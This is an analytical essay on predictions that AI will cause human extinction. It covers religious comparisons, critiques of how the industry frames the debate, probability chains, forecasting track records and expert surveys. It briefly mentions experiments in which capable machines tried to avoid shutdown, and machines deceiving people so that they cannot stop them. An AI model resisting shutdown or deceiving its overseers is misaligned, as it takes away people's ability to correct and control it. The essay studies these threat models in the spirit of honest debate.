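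- The world is divided in two. In the machine version, mind stands against body, software against hardware and machines against biology.
- Believers feel out of place in the world as it is, because biological brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world will replace this one. Moravec calls it a "Mind Fire" that spreads through the universe.
- People will enter the new world by shedding their mortal condition, which in this case means uploading their minds.

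Geraci also found a two-stage history in both Revelation and the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's writings, technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

This describes the hope of uploading very well. It also fits de Garis, who called his machines godlike and thought some people would build them almost as a religious duty. But it fits most doomsday predictions badly. Yudkowsky and Soares promise no new world to those who heed their warning. They expect everyone, themselves included, to die if someone builds the machine, and life to go on much as before if nobody does.

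Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to doomsday writers. Thelot finds six stages in most prophecies of this kind: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot then matches each stage to something people say about AI. The rescuer, for example, is the researcher who works out how to give a superintelligence the right goals. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

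AI predictions fit this pattern less closely than they appear to. Thelot defines the prophecy as a warning of disaster, but the example from AI is the optimists' promise that technology will free people from their bodies. The six stages also fit some warnings that were true. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer has begun to recover. These events include a corrupt present, a prophecy, a danger to life and a rescue, and the warning was a good basis for policy.

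The *genetic fallacy* is judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Cosmology offers a close parallel. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory and suspected that other scientists liked it because it reminded them of Genesis. He may have been right about them, but in 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, which the theory implied and Hoyle's own did not.

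Two chapters in the collection Eden co-edited make the charge more carefully. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares the hope of living on as software with older hopes of an afterlife. The comparison is useful because both hopes face the same problem. If God made a perfect copy of a dead man, we could fairly ask whether the copy was the same man, and the question is just as hard if engineers make the copy.

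Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that belief in the singularity is *fideistic*, meaning that it rests on faith rather than argument or evidence. They compare it with belief in miracles, because both concern momentous events that are remote in time and that the believer has not seen. They conclude only that people who expect the singularity have no good grounds for doing so, which leaves open whether it will happen and so avoids the genetic fallacy. But whether they are right depends on the arguments for the singularity. Chalmers gives numbered premises and says which he is least sure of. Thorstad finds these premises weak, but Chalmers offers them for others to attack, so he isn't asking anyone to take the conclusion on faith.

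The religious comparison can still help with judging evidence. If a person would hold a belief whatever happened, her holding it is no evidence that it is true. Geraci and Robinson describe a religious group in Bedford, the Panacea Society, whose members owned a sealed box of prophecies by Joanna Southcott, who died in 1814. They campaigned for the bishops of England to open it. The bishops ignored them and the box is still shut, so nobody can show that its prophecies are false. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim similarly can't be shown false until somebody builds a superintelligence. But some of the claims that support it can be tested earlier. For example, if more capable machines had never tried to avoid shutdown in experiments, that would have counted against instrumental convergence.

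Vermeer's own work shows that researchers can examine at least some of the assumptions. He and colleagues at RAND studied whether AI could bring about extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but they found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. These findings bear directly on premise 5 of the shared argument, that humans will be unable to stop the machines.

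The comparison is also a reason to look at motives. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and has said that he hopes to live long enough to live forever, so he has an obvious reason to want the singularity to come early. A prediction of one's own death is harder to explain as wishful thinking, although being among the few who see a disaster coming has attractions too. Motives like these are a reason to check someone's arguments more carefully, but they can't replace checking them.

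### Ball and the framing of the debate

Ball looks for a business motive, arguing in his October 2026 essay that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks the public has been "groomed for years" to be awestruck. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In his view, talk of danger then makes the inventors look good, since only a genius could build something so deadly. The companies also promote the idea that technical progress is more or less a law of nature, which makes stopping seem impossible. Ball says the real answer to them is to address this framing rather than the numbers.

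The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes on how the news "constructs" expertise, had made a similar complaint in May. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Ball is right about expertise. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on war, government or how societies respond to danger, and several premises of the shared argument concern those subjects. Some insiders agree that listeners should be wary of them. After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*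 reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

But the industry didn't invent the story. Vinge, Warwick and Joy published their warnings between 1993 and 2000, and Bostrom's book came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months listening to such warnings in San Francisco, London and Oxford around that time, when AI was still an abstract notion for most people. He wasn't persuaded, but he heard nearly everything that the newspapers discovered in September 2026.

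Belief in the doomsday story helped to create the AI industry. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and late that year he helped to found OpenAI. Some of the people who now run AI companies believed in the danger before they had anything to sell. This supports part of Ball's case, because it explains how one version of the worry, in which the right people must build the machine first, attracted so much money. But it also undermines the suggestion that the worry is a sales pitch.

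The same warning can also serve opposite purposes. The Los Angeles Times mentions reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, includes a warning that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Ball could read that as a boast about the product's power, but companies list dangers in a prospectus so that investors can't later sue them for hiding any. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as advertising.

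Ball's argument works best as a criticism of how much attention the prediction gets and who gets to speak about it. It doesn't show whether machines will kill everyone, because that doesn't depend on who framed the debate. The probabilities Ball sets aside still need examining.

### Chains and alternatives

Özkural's general objection is that doomsday writers ask their readers to accept a long chain of unlikely events, which usually leads to a conclusion with a very low probability. He compares the result to Bertrand Russell's teapot, a china pot supposedly orbiting the sun, which nobody should believe in even though it can't be disproved.

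The arithmetic is simple. If a disaster requires six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If each step has a 50 per cent chance, it is

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

Modest disagreements about each step can therefore lead to very different estimates of the chance of disaster. Someone who thinks every step is likely should put it at about a quarter, while someone who thinks every step has an even chance should put it below 2 per cent.

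The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a real estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The first of his six steps was that by 2070 people become able to build capable machines that plan and act. The fifth was that such machines permanently disempower humanity, and the sixth was that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gave the six steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

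Multiplying is right only if the disaster needs every step. Özkural quotes four claims that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attributes to doomsday writers:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. A human-level machine would probably improve itself enormously, and people could do little to stop it.
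4. Unless its makers had proved it friendly beforehand, the resulting machine would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Özkural suggests giving each of the four claims a low probability, which makes it very improbable that all four are true. But claims 1 and 2 are separate reasons for claim 4. Claim 1 matters if the makers fail to give the machine anything like human values, and claim 2 matters if they succeed only imperfectly. Since the danger doesn't require both, multiplying their probabilities understates it.

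We can tell the two structures apart by supposing that one claim is false. The claim is a link in a chain if the conclusion then loses its support, and one of several alternatives if something else still supports it. The five premises of the shared argument form a chain, since without human-level machines, for instance, there is nothing to fear. But several of the premises can be true in more than one way. For example, people may fail to stop the machines because they lose a fight or because the machines deceive them.

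Alternatives add up quickly. If there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that humanity avoids all of them is 0.95⁵, so the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Each route is unlikely on its own, but their combined probability is close to that of the chain with 80 per cent links. Refuting one route doesn't end the danger, because it lowers the total only to about 19 per cent.

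Survival can also require a chain of conditions. In 2022 Soares argued that humanity is doomed unless many separate things go right. If survival needs six things and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and of doom 74 per cent. The result therefore depends largely on which outcome is assumed to need the long list of conditions. Justifying Soares's choice requires showing that a machine is dangerous by default, which depends on premises 3 and 4, not on arithmetic.

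The calculations above for six coin-toss steps and five routes assume that learning the outcome of one wouldn't change the odds of the others. The table shows how much this assumption affects the results when the probability of each step or route stays the same.

| How the steps or routes are related | Six steps at 50 per cent each, all needed | Five routes at 5 per cent each, one enough |
|---|---|---|
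| Independent | 1.6 per cent | 23 per cent |
| All happen together or not at all | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Never happen together | 0 | 25 per cent |

Steps towards doom are likely to go together. Suppose there are six safeguards against a dangerous machine, and nobody knows whether such machines are hard or easy to control. If they are hard to control, each safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and if they are easy, 10 per cent. With even odds between the two, each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing. But the chance that all six fail isn't 1.6 per cent. It is

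½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

One unknown fact about the machines raises the danger about seventeenfold, because it affects every safeguard at once. Carlsmith avoided the mistake of treating the steps as independent by estimating each one on the assumption that the previous ones had happened. This is hard to do sincerely, because a person who thinks machines are easy to control has to imagine that the first five safeguards have failed, and then admit that she was probably wrong about the sixth too.

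When any one of several routes could lead to doom, a shared cause lowers the total probability. All the routes in the doomsday predictions need machines at least as intelligent as people. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such machines and, if they exist, each of five routes independently has a 10 per cent chance. Each route then has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is about 20 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if the routes were fully independent. If all five are the same route described differently, the total is only 5 per cent. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that grows orchids are two examples of the same danger, so counting them separately would overstate the total.

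### What became of earlier forecasts

Forecasters can be right for bad reasons, so Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, proposes judging their reasons separately from their results. He judges the results by counting the predictions that came true, the predictions that didn't, and the developments that the forecaster failed to foresee. He applies this to both novelists and professional futurists. *Star Trek* did well on portable communicators and voice-operated computers, but arguably missed the internet. In Michael Moorcock's 1970s novels about the end of time, people with almost unlimited powers have to fly to the other side of the planet to find out what is happening there.

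People who predict the singularity and people who doubt it both have mixed records by this standard. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, within the century | It did not appear |
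| Hofstadter, 1979: no pure chess program will beat everyone | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | No generally superhuman machine existed in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not passed |
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a century before a computer wins at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, in 2016 |
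| Warwick, 1999: computers as powerful as brains in 20 to 30 years | The largest computers reached common estimates of the brain's speed by 2022 |
| Warwick, about 2002: a port in the brain within a decade | Nobody built one that could feed in a simulated world |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity in 2045 | Still open |

Warwick's forecast about computing power came true, but the human farms he feared did not appear. Enthusiasts have generally been better at predicting hardware than its effects.

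Kurzweil also made many smaller forecasts that people can already score. He reviewed 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of a similar set to be right. However, one of Kurzweil's boldest forecasts now looks quite good. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who had five minutes took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, though a longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass.

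In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters most often put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. A date in that range is close enough to be exciting but too distant for the prediction to be proved wrong soon.

Some sceptics have repeatedly had to back down. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls that in 2023 Pinker doubted the technology would improve exponentially and pointed to models that couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. Later models easily answered such questions. Alexander disagrees with Pinker and chose the examples, but Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models.

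Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. One miss proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen, but estimates of extinction risk depend partly on how fast AI is expected to progress.

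Nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world, but any such list would contain only failures, even if the latest prediction turns out to be right, because everyone who reads it has survived so far. The list is still a good reason to distrust the methods behind those dates, which were mostly readings of scripture. It is much weaker evidence against a prediction made by a different method.

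Survival won't refute the more moderate predictions either. Hubinger's estimate of somewhat more than 10 per cent already makes it most likely that everyone will be alive in 2036. A better way to judge such forecasters is by their record on the many smaller predictions about what machines will be able to do and how they will behave.

### Surveys of extinction risk

The largest surveys of expert opinion come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future four times. Katja Grace led all four, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. The newest results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The figures below are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

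The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level catastrophe was 18.3 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

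These figures cover more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from 2023, which concerned AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected machines to take over and treat people well could therefore give a high figure. The question set no deadline.

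The median answer doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a year later, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People who are guessing tend to choose round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a fairly small change of opinion near the middle can double the median.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that, in the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome when asked about the whole range from very good to very bad. When they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the share was between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the version. One version was only about disasters that happen because people can't control AI, and its median was 10 per cent, twice that of the general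 question, although it covered fewer cases. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but this is the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found, in which naming a cause makes an event seem more likely.

The researchers' dates are no more consistent. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. The date for tasks has also changed between surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The latest date is close to the result of a still earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which found even odds of high-level machine intelligence between about 2040 and 2050.

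The low response rate, down from 21 per cent in 2016, adds to the uncertainty because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. In the extreme and very unlikely case that no non-respondent would have given at least 10 per cent, the share doing so would fall from 51 to about 4 per cent. Portfolio reports that the survey also probably included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the organisers used to find participants. It isn't clear whether including more of them would raise or lower the figures.

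Other groups have given very different estimates. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament with another group of nine forecasters. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of AI researchers by Cybernews in October 2026. An audience at a public event at Harvard also answered a version of the AI Impacts question.

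| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5 per cent |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10 per cent |
| Harvard audience | The same, if AI development goes "unimpeded" | Average 50.5 per cent |
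| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4 per cent called it very plausible |

The figure in the last row is a share of people, not a probability, and a "major risk" could mean something much less severe than extinction. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so its answer mostly reflects who came. Palisade's interviews, in which former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, have a similar selection problem. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

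The superforecasters' estimate and the nine forecasters' estimate are harder to reconcile. Their questions differed, since one covered another century and didn't require everyone to die, but that hardly explains an eightyfold gap. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed, concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and that we therefore learn little about the world from them. She is probably right that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk. But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and her argument doesn't support that, because without a reliable method nobody can know that the risk is small.
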